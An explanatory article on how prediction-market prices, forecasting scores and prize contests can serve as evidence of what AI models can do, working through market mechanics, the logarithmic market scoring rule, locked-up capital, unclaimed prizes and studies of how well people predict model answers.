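# Prediction markets and challenge contests as evidence of what AI systems can do

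## What a prediction market and a challenge contest ask about an AI system

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens, such as a candidate winning an election or a company's AI model (the trained program at the core of a product like ChatGPT) reaching the top of a ranking by the end of the year. Traders will pay more for a contract if they think the event is more likely, so one can read the price, with some care, as a probability. A challenge contest offers a prize, or only recognition, to anyone who gets an AI system to perform a stated task.

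People use prediction markets and challenge contests to find out what AI models can do. Traders in a market profit from correctly predicting what will happen, even if they couldn't make it happen themselves, whereas contestants have to make it happen in front of a judge.

### How a price becomes a probability

In the simplest contract, a YES share pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, and a NO share does the reverse. Kalshi, a US exchange under federal oversight, explains in *What Is Event Contract* that it pairs an offer to buy YES with an offer to buy NO when the two prices sum to $1. For example, one trader puts in 40 cents and the other 60, and whoever is right receives the dollar.

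If the event has a 40% chance of happening, a YES share is worth 40 cents on average, so a trader who thinks the price is wrong has a reason to buy or sell. Manifold, a betting site that uses its own currency, gives the example of a share that costs $0.50 when the true chance is 60%. The buyer expects to make 0.60 × $1 − $0.50, or $0.10 a share. Buying pushes the price up until nobody sees a gain worth the trouble. The *Prediction Market FAQ* on the blog Astral Codex Ten argues that either a market is, over the long run, at least as good as the best available expert, or anyone can get rich by betting on whatever the expert thinks.

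The dilemma holds only if people notice the error and can cheaply bet against it, which isn't always so. Kalshi's *How to Read Probabilities* lists fees, the gap between buying and selling prices, thin trading and limits on traders' capital among the reasons why prices drift. Another is hedging. A translator who fears the next model might buy YES on its release at more than she thinks it is worth, as a kind of insurance. Bets on distant events also tie up traders' capital until the question resolves, a problem that Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) raise about bets on human-level AI in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. If a trader is 90% sure of something that will settle in ten years, a share at 80 cents looks cheap, but the expected gain is little more than 1% a year, which a savings account may well beat. So a price of 63 cents is decent evidence of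 a probability near 63% on a busy market about next month, but much weaker evidence on a quiet market about 2036.

### The rules behind the title

Traders bet on a contract's resolution criteria, not its title. These criteria are the written rules that decide whether the question ends as YES, NO or void. The resolver is the person, company or voting system that applies them. Polymarket, a large real-money market that runs on cryptocurrency, says its rules include a source for the outcome, an end date and instructions for edge cases, and it tells traders to read them before trading. No set of rules covers everything. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* observes that people in this business obsess over finicky criteria and still get caught out. *It's Not on the House*, by the law firm Steptoe, describes how Kalshi and Polymarket interpreted the same Super Bowl halftime appearance differently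 under their separate terms.

The big platforms differ in who resolves a market and in what participants have at stake. On Kalshi, a staff member decides whether the event meets the criteria. On Polymarket, anyone can propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750, and others then have two hours to dispute it. The first dispute starts a new round of proposals, and a second leads to a vote among holders of the cryptocurrency UMA.

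Manifold uses a play-money currency called mana, which users can't turn into cash. New users get 1,000 mana free. Anyone can write a question, and whoever wrote it resolves it, using their own judgement if they like, though moderators overturn the result in exceptional cases. This makes it easy to ask whether a model can do some small, unusual task. In *Manifold Markets* (2024), a comparison of several sites, the trader Bayesian Investor writes that play money frees Manifold from the gambling and financial rules that stifle experiments elsewhere. The trader also thinks play money gives up an important protection, because on a large real-money market, anyone trying to push a price the wrong way may have to spend without limit against the people betting it back.

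Metaculus resembles these sites but is not a prediction market, because nobody buys shares. Forecasters enter probabilities, the site takes their median with more weight on recent forecasts, and a scoring rule later ranks the forecasters. Some questions belong to tournaments in which the most accurate forecasters share a cash prize. Administrators resolve the questions. They can declare a question Ambiguous if nobody can establish what happened, or Annulled if events overturned an assumption behind it, and in either case it doesn't count towards anyone's score.

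A market price and a median forecast mean slightly different things, because a wealthy trader with a strong conviction can shift the price a long way, while a single forecaster, however sure, hardly moves the median.

### The parts of a challenge contest

A contest also stands or falls by its rules. Suppose a bookkeeper offers $500 to anyone who can get an AI model to add up a shoebox of forty crumpled till receipts from photographs, with the total correct to the penny. She has to settle six things before the offer means much:

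- the task: which receipts, and what counts as the total when one of them is half torn off
- the permitted model and tools: one named model or any, and whether it may use a calculator
- the pass mark: one correct total, or nine out of ten
- the deadline
- the judge, who does the job that a resolver does for a contract
- the prize, which has to be worth a competent person's weekend

The second item matters more than it looks. A prompt is what a user gives the model, in this case text and photographs. With a one-line prompt, the model may misread a few sevens and get the total wrong. A contestant could instead build a scaffold, which is software around the model that gives it tools, memory or many attempts. This scaffold might crop each photograph, have the model read every receipt twice, and pass the figures to a calculator. If the total is now right, the contestant has done some elicitation,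 which is the work of getting a model to show an ability it has. Elicitation can also include further training. The calculator did the adding, which matters if the bookkeeper wanted to learn about the model alone but not if she wanted her receipts added up, so the rules have to specify which of these is the goal.

A pass mark can mislead if contestants can practise on the problems the judge will use, because they may tune their software to those problems and learn little about any others. Organisers can prevent this with a hidden test set, a stock of problems that they keep from contestants.

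### Four questions about one shoebox

People who say "AI can do X" or "AI can't do X" often mean quite different things, as the shoebox shows.

A challenge contest can show whether a model can do a task at all. If a contestant runs the model fifty times on a forty-item sum and it gets the exact total three times, it can do the task, because luck is very unlikely to produce a total that is correct to the penny. Three correct answers in fifty would show nothing on a task with a yes-or-no answer, since the model could get that many by guessing.

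*Does it do the task reliably?* It succeeds three times in fifty, or 6% of the time, so the bookkeeper would be unwise to use it for her tax return. The prize in a contest that required nine correct boxes out of ten would go unclaimed.

Whether someone will demonstrate a capability by a given date depends on people as much as on the model. A $500 prize may be too small for anyone to try, or an engineer at the company that made the model may have already succeeded and told no one. Sarma and colleagues, writing for the research organisation RAND, distinguish between when a capability first exists, which they expect to happen inside the developer, and when it reaches widely used products. An outsider who waits for a public demonstration may therefore learn of a capability some time after it first exists.

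Some contracts depend on whether a named source reports a success. Suppose somebody succeeds and posts a film of it on 30 December. A contract that resolves on a particular website's results table still resolves NO if the site next updates in January, after the deadline. The table could also show a success that the model would not repeat on a new shoebox of receipts. This could happen if the results came from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method used to compare models, and the benchmark's receipts had leaked into the model's training data.

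Contracts on the "top AI model" are settled entirely by what Chatbot Arena reports. This public leaderboard ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers. Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?* reproduces the rules of one such contract, which resolved to the company with the highest score at noon, New York time, on 31 December 2025. In a tie, the company whose name came first in the alphabet would win, so Google would beat xAI. Another contract, in Accrue's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?*, covers 2026 and resolves to NO if the leaderboard disappears for good, whatever models can do by then. It uses scores with "style control" off, while the 2025 contract used scores with it on. That setting adjusts for the length and formatting of answers, and it can change the order of the models.

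The result of a bet also depends on which dates count. Kalshi has written terms for a bet on which model ranks first at 10 a.m. on a given date, and for another on whether a company holds first place on at least one day before the date. A bet on a company that led for one week in the autumn would win under the second set of terms but could easily lose under the first.

Traders need something they can check, and a leaderboard at noon is easy to check. But a price of 80 cents on "top AI model" is a forecast about a table of user votes, and treating it as a forecast about ability needs a separate argument. Sarma and colleagues find the same narrowing in questions about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most work. A platform has to replace the broad idea with concrete criteria, which are usually easier to meet, so the forecast dates are probably earlier than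 they would be for the broad idea.

### Why not leave it to the testers

Laboratories test their own models before release, and outside evaluators test them too, but these tests can miss a lot, which is part of the case for adding bets and prizes. A tester has a few weeks and a handful of ideas about how to prompt the model, and Dardaman and Gupta (2023), in *Asking Better Questions*, noted that users can elicit new abilities well after a model's release. An open prize encourages people unknown to the laboratory to keep looking for them. Benchmarks also become less useful over time, and according to the RAND report (which language models largely drafted, under human direction and checking), models often score near the ceiling on leading ones in less than two years. Laboratories also have a commercial interest in how capable their models appear, which is one reason Sarma and colleagues want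 forecasting bodies to be independent of the companies whose future they forecast. Markets only partly address this conflict of interest, since people with a stake in AI companies can trade too, and a contract that settles on a leaderboard inherits the leaderboard's flaws. Speed is a better argument for markets, because prices can move within hours of a new model's release, while the large expert surveys come out about once a year.

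### Scoring a forecast

A single forecast is hard to judge. If someone gives an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, they may still have been right about the odds. Many forecasts are easier to judge because we can check their calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 70% happen about 70% of the time.

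Calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful. Suppose three people forecast whether a model will pass each of ten tasks, and it passes five. Ana gives every task a 50% chance. Ben gives five tasks an 80% chance and the other five 20%, and the model passes four from his first group and one from his second. Ana and Ben are both perfectly calibrated on these tasks, although ten forecasts are far too few to establish calibration in practice. But only Ben separated the tasks the model was likely to pass from those it was likely to fail. Cleo sorts the tasks as Ben does but gives them 99% and 1%, so she separates them equally well but is overconfident.

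Two common scores, the Brier score and the log score, show the difference. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. If Ben gives the model an 80% chance of passing, the gap is 0.2 if it passes and 0.8 if it fails, which gives squared gaps of 0.04 and 0.64. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It is zero for certainty in the right answer and falls without limit as that probability approaches zero, so higher is better.

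| Forecaster | Stated chances | Average Brier score | Average log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50% on all ten | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| Ben | 80% on five, 20% on five | 0.16 | −0.50 |
| Cleo | 99% on five, 1% on five | 0.20 | −0.93 |

Ben has the best Brier score and the best log score. Cleo beats Ana on the Brier score but loses to her on the log score, because the log score penalizes confident mistakes heavily and Cleo made two. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* illustrates this with a forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9%, which raises the score by 0.009 if the event happens and lowers it by 2.3 if it doesn't. Analysts also use the Brier skill score, the proportional improvement over always stating the base rate, which here is 50%. Ana's is 0, Ben's is 0.36 and Cleo's is 0.22.

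Both rules are "proper", which means that forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. Some plausible rules are not. Metaculus gives the example of a rule that awards the probability assigned to the correct outcome. When the question is whether a die will land on six, a forecaster who honestly says 17% averages 0.72, while one who pretends to believe 5% averages 0.80. Under the log score, the honest forecast does better, averaging −0.45 compared with −0.54.

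An analyst can score a market in the same way by treating its price at some moment as a forecast, though the score depends a good deal on the moment chosen. A discussion under *Exploring Metaculus Community Predictions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes two Brier scores for the Metaculus record from around March 2023. The score was 0.092 for forecasts as they stood when each question resolved, when the answer was often nearly known, and 0.126 for forecasts over the whole period in which the questions were open.

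## Theory: what a price or an unclaimed prize can reveal

Ana, Ben and Cleo made their forecasts separately and were graded afterwards with a scoring rule. A market produces one shared forecast, but it needs people who will bet against each other, and a narrow question about what an AI model can do may attract nobody. The economist Robin Hanson worked out how to combine scoring rules with markets. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) describes his scheme, in which there is always one current forecast and anyone can replace it. When the question resolves, each forecaster receives the score of their own forecast and pays the score of the one they replaced, so they tend to gain if they improved the forecast and lose if they made it worse.

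Because the payments in the middle cancel out, the sponsor who funds the market pays only the difference between the last forecast's score and the first one's, however many people take part. Hanson (2003) points out in *Combinatorial Information Market Design* that the scheme works as an ordinary scoring rule if only one person takes part.

### The logarithmic market scoring rule

When the score is the log score, the scheme is the logarithmic market scoring rule, and a program can run it as a shop that always has YES and NO shares for sale. Let Y and N be the numbers of YES and NO shares sold so far. The program keeps track of a cost function:

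C = b ln(e^(Y/b) + e^(N/b))

A buyer pays the amount by which the purchase raises C. The price of a YES share is the rate at which C rises as Y grows:

price of YES = e^(Y/b) / (e^(Y/b) + e^(N/b))

The price of NO has the same form with N in the numerator, so the two prices always sum to $1. The sponsor chooses b, which sets how much money it takes to move the price. Before anyone trades, Y and N are both zero, each price is 50 cents and C is b ln 2.

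The sponsor can't lose more than b ln 2 on a yes/no contract, which is $69.31 if b = 100. If the event happens, the program owes $1 on each of the Y shares. It has collected C − b ln 2, so its loss is Y − C + b ln 2. This is less than b ln 2 because C is b times the logarithm of e^(Y/b) plus a positive term, which makes C larger than Y. The same argument works for NO. *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) gives the general limit as b ln n for n outcomes, and *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets* (2016) adds that a limit of this kind holds even if the traders know the answer perfectly.

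Suppose a trader wants to move the price from 50% to 80%. The odds have to go from 1:1 to 4:1, so e^(Y/100) has to equal 4, which takes 100 ln 4, or about 138.6 YES shares. They cost 100 ln 5 − 100 ln 2, or about $91.60. If the event happens, the shares pay about $138.60, for a profit of about $47; otherwise the trader loses the $91.60. The log score gives the same profit more quickly, since 100 × (ln 0.8 − ln 0.5) is also about 47.

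A trader who believes 80% expects to make about $19.3 from this purchase. Stopping at 70% would make $16.7 on average, and continuing to 90% only $14.8, so the trader does best by stopping at their own belief. Buying in small lots doesn't lower the total cost, because it depends only on where the price starts and ends, a property that *LOPMM* (2026) calls path independence.

| Price moved from 50% to | YES shares bought | Cost, and loss if NO | Gain if YES |
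|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40.5 | $22.3 | $18.2 |
| 80% | 138.6 | $91.6 | $47.0 |
| 95% | 294.4 | $230.3 | $64.2 |
| 99% | 459.5 | $391.2 | $68.3 |

### Paying someone who has found a prompt

In the bookkeeper's shoebox example, a contract could pay if anyone publicly shows a certain model adding up the receipts to the penny by 31 December. An accountant has privately found a prompt that works every time she tries it. She puts the chance of YES at 95% rather than 100% because the resolver might reject her video of it on a technicality. With b = 100 and the price at 50%, she spends $230.3 to move the price to 95%, then posts the video. If the resolver accepts it, she makes a profit of $64.2.

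She has a reason to publish as well as to trade, because the contract pays only if there is a public demonstration. If she had bought shares and kept quiet, others could have inferred from the price that somebody was confident, but not how to write the prompt.

Her reward depends on how wrong the price was when she arrived. If others had already raised it to 95%, she could make at most $5 by pushing it higher. Her reward also depends on her budget. With $50, she can raise the price from 50% to only about 70%, and an onlooker can't distinguish her from a richer trader who has no prompt and mildly favours YES.

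Kalshi and Polymarket match traders with one another, so no sponsor puts up the $69. The accountant's profit has to come from people who bet on NO, and they have good reason to suspect that a keen buyer may know more than they do. Hanson remarks that betting in ordinary markets seems irrational for most bettors, whereas a subsidised market offers informed traders a profit without needing anyone to take the other side. This is a strong argument for subsidising obscure questions about AI models, where one or two people may know the answer. If the market starts at 50%, a sponsor who wants to offer close to $500 for the information needs a b of about 720.

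### When the price differs from what traders believe

Traders have different amounts of money and different appetites for risk, so a price need not equal their average belief, even though people often describe it as "what the market believes". The accountant with $50 is one example. Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, analyzed a market where traders have limited budgets and don't mind risk. Each trader spends their whole budget on YES if they think the event is more likely than the price implies, and on NO otherwise.

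A dollar buys 1/price YES shares or 1/(1 − price) NO shares, and the market needs equal numbers of both, so the share of the money bet on YES must equal the price. At a price of 80 cents, 80% of the money belongs to people who put the chance above 80%, but the average belief could be anywhere from about 64% to about 96%. It is about 64% if the YES bettors put the chance just above 80% and the NO bettors are sure the event won't happen. It is about 96% if the YES bettors are sure it will happen and the NO bettors put the chance just below 80%. In general, the average lies between the square of the price and twice the price minus its square, so a price of 50 cents is consistent with an average anywhere from 25% to 75%.

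Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that hardly anyone bets as Manski's model assumes. They first assume that traders have logarithmic utility, meaning that doubling one's money feels equally good whether one starts with $100 or $100,000. Such a trader with $1,000 who thinks an event is 80% likely bets $600 when the price is 50 cents. If all traders are like this, the price equals their average belief, weighted by wealth. With other attitudes to risk, the price differs from this average, but usually only slightly. When beliefs span about ten percentage points, the price is typically within one point of the average. The gap is largest when the price is near $0 or $1, and when traders don't mind risk at all, as in Manski's model.

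They also tested this on the 2004 US presidential election. On the eve of the vote, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost 55 cents, and about 62% of people polled thought he was more likely to win. They worked out which spreads of belief could produce both numbers, and the average belief was close to 55% under every assumption they tried. In his final version, Manski accepts the result for logarithmic utility but adds that other kinds of risk aversion lead to other relationships between price and average belief, so he still calls the interpretation of prices subtle.

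Wolfers and Zitzewitz have the stronger argument for elections, where everyone reads much the same polls. Their reassurance is weaker for a question about an AI model's abilities. They make an exception for beliefs that are very spread out or split into two camps, and private testing can easily produce such a split. Suppose people who have seen the model add up the receipts correctly hold a tenth of the money and think there is a 99% chance that it can do the task, while everyone else thinks the chance is 5%. In Manski's model the price is 10%. With logarithmic utility it is 14.4%, which is exactly the average belief but still a terrible forecast, since the model can do the task.

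So average belief may be the wrong thing to look for. Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) made this point against Manski. It called his paper something of a red herring, because supporters of prediction markets claim that the price is a good predictor of the event, and nobody had said it was the average belief. That is fair, but it doesn't explain how the price gets from 10% to near 99%. The price could rise that far if the informed traders had more money. Wolfers and Zitzewitz suggest that they might come to have it, if accurate traders grow richer over time, though that is little help on a new question if the only expert has just started trading. The price could also rise if the doubters changed their minds, but in Manski's model a small change isn't enough. A doubter who sees the price at 10% and moves from 5% to 8% still thinks YES is overpriced and still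 bets everything on NO, so the price stays where it is. A public demonstration would change doubters' beliefs much more, and so could move the price.

### What locked-up money does to a price

Like the ten-year bet at 80 cents, a contract that settles in five years can be wrongly priced and still not worth trading. Suppose a trader gives it a 90% chance of YES. She could earn 5% a year elsewhere, the platform pays nothing on her stake, and she cares only about her average return. Over five years, a dollar invested elsewhere grows to about $1.276. She expects a YES share to pay $0.90 on average, so she should buy one only below 0.90/1.276, or about 70.5 cents. She expects a NO share to pay $0.10 on average, so she should buy one only below about 7.8 cents, when YES costs more than about 92.2 cents.

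She has no reason to trade when the price is between 70.5% and 92.2%. That range extends almost 20 points below her belief but only about 2 above it, because YES costs more than NO and buying it locks up more money. With one year to wait, the range shrinks to between 85.7% and 90.5%.

Maresca (2026) reviews earlier research on this in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* The economist Werner Antweiler showed that the uneven cost of the two sides of a bet should pull prices towards 50%. Page and Clemen found this pattern in more than 500,000 trades across 1,787 markets on the betting exchange Intrade. When the outcome was a long way off, contracts on likely events were underpriced and contracts on unlikely events were overpriced.

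More recent data from Polymarket show how much a long wait for payment can lower a contract's price. For months in 2025, a NO share on whether Jesus Christ would return that year cost about 96 cents. In *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, Gebele and Matthes (2026) interpret this as the price of a nearly certain dollar paid later, with the buyer earning about 4.2% for waiting. They treat a price as the probability multiplied by a discount for the wait, and they estimated the discount from contracts that had stayed at 90 cents or more for at least a week without a large reversal. The implied return averaged between 3.1% and 6.9% a year, depending on the method. Among contracts priced at 90 cents or more, longer waits went with prices further below the share of contracts that paid out. Correcting for the discount removed between 48% and 88% of that pattern.

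Some of the measured discount may be real doubt about the outcome, which would make the discount look too large. Correcting for it also improved overall accuracy very little. Even for contracts more than 180 days from settlement, the Brier score improved by only 0.6%, because most of the error came from not knowing what would happen. Locked-up money therefore matters most for prices near 0 or 100. If a near-certain NO sells for 96 cents, YES sells for about 4. A 4-cent price on an AI milestone several years away may mean only that nobody wants to tie up 96 cents to correct it.

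Paying interest on stakes should reduce the bias that long waits cause in prices. Interest was so new that no market lasting more than about a year and a half had paid it from start to finish, so Maresca tested it in a simulation with language models as the traders. The true probability was known, and the traders had the same information whether the wait was four days or two years. Without interest, the longer wait biased prices by 0.72 percentage points, far less than the 4.7 to 10.9 points that Page and Clemen had found among real traders. Interest removed about 83% of the loss of accuracy and raised the share of wealth in the market from 17% to 62%. The direction of these effects is believable, but their size is less so, because language models may trade more rationally than people do.

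Platforms differ in whether they pay interest on money tied up in bets. In October 2024, Kalshi began paying 4.05% a year on both cash and open positions. It now lists a variable rate of 3.50% for eligible users in the United States with an average balance of at least $250. Polymarket pays 4.00%, but only on selected markets, and its March 2026 list covered elections, political leaders and a ceasefire, with nothing about AI. Manifold's play money, mana, can't earn interest in a bank, but a user who stakes it on a question that resolves in 2036 can't use it on next week's question. Metaculus forecasters stake nothing, so they have nothing tied up.

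Kalshi calculates its interest on the current value of a position. If the price stayed the same for the five years, the trader who believes 90% would not trade at prices between about 83% and 91%. Without interest, that range would be 70.5% to 92.2%. The much narrower range makes a Kalshi price on a distant event somewhat easier to read as a probability than the same price on a Polymarket contract that pays no interest. Gebele and Matthes did find that near-certain contracts stayed closer to a dollar on Kalshi, though the two exchanges also differ in other ways, including their users and fees.

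### What an unclaimed prize shows

The accountant could also have entered a contest, which would have required her to hand over the prompt. A win is good evidence because the judge has seen the model do the task under the rules, with the permitted tools, and other people can try the winning prompt themselves. The main danger is that an entry may win by luck. If a model has a 2% chance of passing a test by guessing, at least one of a hundred entrants with one attempt each will pass by luck about 87% of the time. The judge can guard against this by rerunning the winning entry on new problems.

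It is harder to know what to make of a prize that nobody wins. The model may be unable to do the task, or it may be able to and nobody found out how. Let q be the probability, before the contest, that the model can do the task under the rules. Let p be the chance that one serious entrant finds a way if there is one, and n the number of serious entrants. If the model is able, and the entrants search independently, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. If it is unable, they are bound to fail. Bayes' rule then gives

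P(able | unclaimed) = q(1 − p)^n / (q(1 − p)^n + 1 − q)

The top line is the chance that the model is able and everyone misses it, and the bottom line adds the chance that it is unable. If q is 50% and p is 10%, an unclaimed prize with two serious entrants leaves a 45% chance that the model can do the task. With ten entrants it leaves 26%. These are the figures for other values of p, still starting from 50%:

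| Chance that one entrant finds a way | 2 entrants | 10 entrants | 50 entrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49% | 47% | 38% |
| 10% | 45% | 26% | 0.5% |
| 30% | 33% | 3% | almost 0 |

An organiser usually knows n roughly but knows very little about p. Fifty failures almost rule out an ability that one entrant in ten would find, but they leave a 38% chance that an ability exists that only one in a hundred would find. The number of failed attempts therefore means little without some idea of how hard the ability would be to discover. The effective p is also lower when people who already have a working prompt keep it for commercial use or have employers who forbid them to enter.

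### If the entrants don't search independently

The formula assumes that when the model is able, one entrant's failure doesn't affect the next one's chances. But real contestants read the same guides and forum threads. In the extreme case, all ten try the same prompt and amount to one entrant, so the chance that the model is able, given the unclaimed prize, is 47% instead of 26%.

A milder version is more realistic. Suppose that if the model is able, there is an even chance that ordinary methods will bring the ability out, in which case each entrant succeeds with probability 20%. Otherwise the trick needed is so strange that nobody using those methods will find it. If the model is able, each entrant still has a 10% chance on average, as before. But after ten failures the chance that the model is able is 36%, and it never drops below a third, even after a thousand failures, because later entrants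 are trying the same ordinary methods.

When entrants share a blind spot like this, the simple formula makes an unclaimed prize look like stronger evidence than it is. The formula can also understate the evidence when contestants publish what they have tried and others avoid repeating it, because each new attempt then covers new ground. In the extreme case, ten entrants could each try a different tenth of all the plausible approaches, and their joint failure would rule the ability out.

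An organiser can check which of these is closer to the truth by asking entrants for logs of their attempts, including failed ones. If ten logs all show versions of one idea, n is closer to one than to ten. For contests that somebody won, one can also count how many people made a serious attempt before the first success, and how many later found a different method.

### How the prize affects the search

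So far p and n have been fixed, but both depend on the prize. Suppose a serious attempt takes a weekend that people value at $400, each entrant has a 10% chance of succeeding if the model can do the task, and everyone thinks there is a 50% chance that it can. If several succeed, the judge picks one at random. A lone entrant has a 5% chance of winning, so the bookkeeper's $500 prize is worth $25 on average and nobody enters. Since nobody tried, the unclaimed prize leaves the chance that the model can do the task at 50%.

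At $10,000, five people enter, because a sixth would bring the average winnings below $400. If all five fail, the chance that the model is able falls to 37%. At $20,000, twenty-two people enter, and if they all fail, the chance falls to 9%. An unclaimed $20,000 prize is therefore much stronger evidence that the model isn't able, because it draws more than four times as many entrants. The exact numbers depend on the made-up weekend, but below some size, an unclaimed prize is almost no evidence of what the model can do.

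When many people compete for one prize, each has less reason to work hard. Ten entrants who each have a 2% chance of finding the trick are together about as likely to find it as two who each have a 10% chance. Economists who study contests long took this as an argument for keeping the field small. Christian Terwiesch and Yi Xu (2008) showed in *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving* that more entrants also bring a greater variety of solutions, which helps an organiser who needs only the best one. In their model, this variety reduces the harm from lower effort and sometimes outweighs it. They also found that a prize that grows with the quality of the solution can restore some of the lost effort. For example, the bookkeeper could pay $50 for each box that comes out right. She would then learn something from an entry that managed six boxes out of ten.

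Kevin Boudreau, Nicola Lacetera and Karim Lakhani (2011) tested the trade-off on 9,661 software contests in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*. Having more competitors reduced effort but made an exceptionally good solution more likely. The loss of effort mattered more when it was fairly clear what a solution would involve, but a larger field improved the overall result for highly uncertain problems, because the greater chance of an exceptional solution outweighed the lost effort.

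Nobody knows beforehand which approach will find a prompt that brings out an unexpected ability, so the search seems suited to an open contest with many entrants. Raising a model's accuracy on receipts from 94% to 95% is closer to routine engineering, which a few well-paid teams may do better.

### Betting on whether the prize will be won

A market can run alongside a contest, with a contract that pays $1 if somebody wins the prize by the deadline. Its price estimates the chance of a win, which can be lower than the chance that the model can do the task, because the prize may go unclaimed even if the model is able. If there is a 50% chance that the model is able (q), and each of ten independent entrants would then have a 10% chance of succeeding (p), the chance of a win is 0.5 × (1 − 0.9^10), or about 33%. A well-informed price of 33 cents can therefore mean a 50% chance that the model is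 able. Apart from lucky wins and mistakes by the judge, the chance that the model is able is at least as high as the chance of a win.

The market also pays people who have nothing to enter in the contest. A researcher who understands why this type of model can't read torn receipts can buy NO. With b = 100, moving the price from 33% to 2% earns her about $37 if she is right. An entrant who spent a weekend on the task and failed can expect much less. In the example, one failure lowers the chance that somebody else will win from 33% to 29%, and trading on that earns about 30 cents on average. An organiser who wants to hear about failed attempts would do better to ask for them directly or pay for the logs.

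Someone with a working prompt can buy YES and then claim the prize. At 33 cents and b = 100, the bet adds at most about $112, which is about 1% of a $10,000 prize but 22% of a $500 one. They could instead bet heavily on NO and keep the prompt secret, so a large market alongside a small prize may discourage people from revealing the prompt the organiser is paying for.

A low price might mean that the task is too hard for the model, or that few people will bother to try. A conditional bet can help to separate these explanations. For example, traders could bet on whether anyone will win *given* that at least ten people make a serious attempt, with stakes returned if fewer do. Hanson proved that under the logarithmic rule such a bet leaves the market's probability that ten people will enter unchanged, so someone who knows about models can trade without disturbing the estimate of someone who knows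 about contests. If there is a 40% chance that exactly ten will enter, and otherwise nobody will, the plain contract should cost about 13 cents and the conditional one about 33, which is closer to the 50% chance that the model can do the task. However, people are more likely to enter a contest that looks winnable, so paying ten reluctant people to take part might not produce a win 33% of the time.

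## Quizzes and experiments in which people predict a model's answers

Traders in prediction markets and entrants in challenge contests both start from a guess about what a model can do. Researchers have tested such guesses directly by asking people how likely a model is to answer a particular question correctly, then checking its answer. These tests leave out budgets, prizes and deadlines, so they show more clearly than markets or contests how well people know the models.

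### A game about GPT-4

In August 2023, five months after OpenAI released GPT-4, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini built an online game called *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge*. He had the impression that most people who speak confidently about what language models can never do don't know what current ones can do. For each of the 28 questions, the player enters a probability that GPT-4 will answer correctly, then finds out whether it did. In the first question, GPT-4 has to name the capital of France. Others involve integration by parts, a restaurant bill and the best move in a game of tic-tac-toe.

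The game uses log loss, which is the log score with its sign reversed, so lower is better. A player who assigns a probability of 50% scores 0.69 whatever happens, and one who assigns 0.1% to the actual outcome scores 6.908. At the end, the site compares the player's score and calibration with everyone else's.

The other players did badly. On one results page, Carlini lists their average loss for each question, and on 26 of the 28 it is above 0.69, the loss from entering 50%. Their average loss across all the questions is about 1.40, twice that amount.

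| Question | Other players' average loss | Probability on the actual result that gives the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of France | 0.118 | 89% |
| Integration by parts | 0.558 | 57% |
| Chess best move | 1.393 | 25% |
| Tic-tac-toe best move | 2.219 | 11% |
| ASCII hello | 2.394 | 9% |

A minority of very confident mistakes could produce these averages even if most guesses were right. Players who gave 99.9% to one result every time and were right on 80% of the questions would still have had an average loss of 1.38.

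For example, the player whose results are on that page was 99.9% sure on 13 questions and right on ten of them. The other three account for 60% of the player's total loss, and entering 50% on those three would have cut their average loss from 1.23 to 0.57. The site labels this player "highly over-confident". It labels a second player "wildly over-confident", although Carlini's page for that player shows no loss above 2.313, which means they never gave the actual outcome less than about a 10% chance. But they were on the wrong side of 50% on half the questions, and someone who predicts no better than chance should stay close to 50%.

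The players don't represent the public or people who trade on AI questions. Most presumably chose to take part, though SIUE, a university in Illinois, set the game as a class exercise. Carlini also invites players to send in questions that reveal surprising abilities or weaknesses, and anyone would do worse on a quiz full of surprises than on one made up of ordinary requests. He warns that the game is about GPT-4 as it was at launch and that current models probably behave very differently. The scores are decent evidence that people state probabilities that are too extreme, but weak evidence of how well anyone would forecast a model released this year.

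### Guessing one answer from another

People usually try a model on a few things and extrapolate. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people extrapolate in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They paid people on Prolific, a site that recruits survey participants, to estimate how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. Participants then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law to logic puzzles.

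For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the model's answer to the first didn't change people's predictions about the second. The researchers therefore included more pairs that were likely to change people's minds, and trained a small language model, BERT, to predict when this would happen. BERT predicted an average chance of change of 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. For example, it predicted that people who saw a model answer a basic question about colour correctly wouldn't change their view of whether it could answer a complex chemistry question, but that they might if it got the colour question wrong.

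Judging from one correct answer how well a language model will answer similar questions can be misleading, though it is a sensible way to judge a chemist. Participants who saw a correct answer to a puzzle about soccer players swapping positions became more confident about a second puzzle with almost the same wording. Llama-2 70B, a model from Meta, solved the first puzzle but failed the second. It also calculated an economic quantity correctly, then got a line of simple arithmetic wrong.

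The researchers next asked which of eight models best matched people's expectations. Let b be a person's belief that the model will answer correctly, and let y be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Each question scores

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

and the total is rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The weight α says how much wrong answers matter. A user who relies on the model whenever they are at least 50% sure of it has α = 1, and one who insists on 99% has α = 99. GPT-4 had the best score of the eight at the 50% threshold, with 0.569, and the worst at 99%, with 0.379. Alpaca, a much weaker model, scored 0.466 and 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes are costly.

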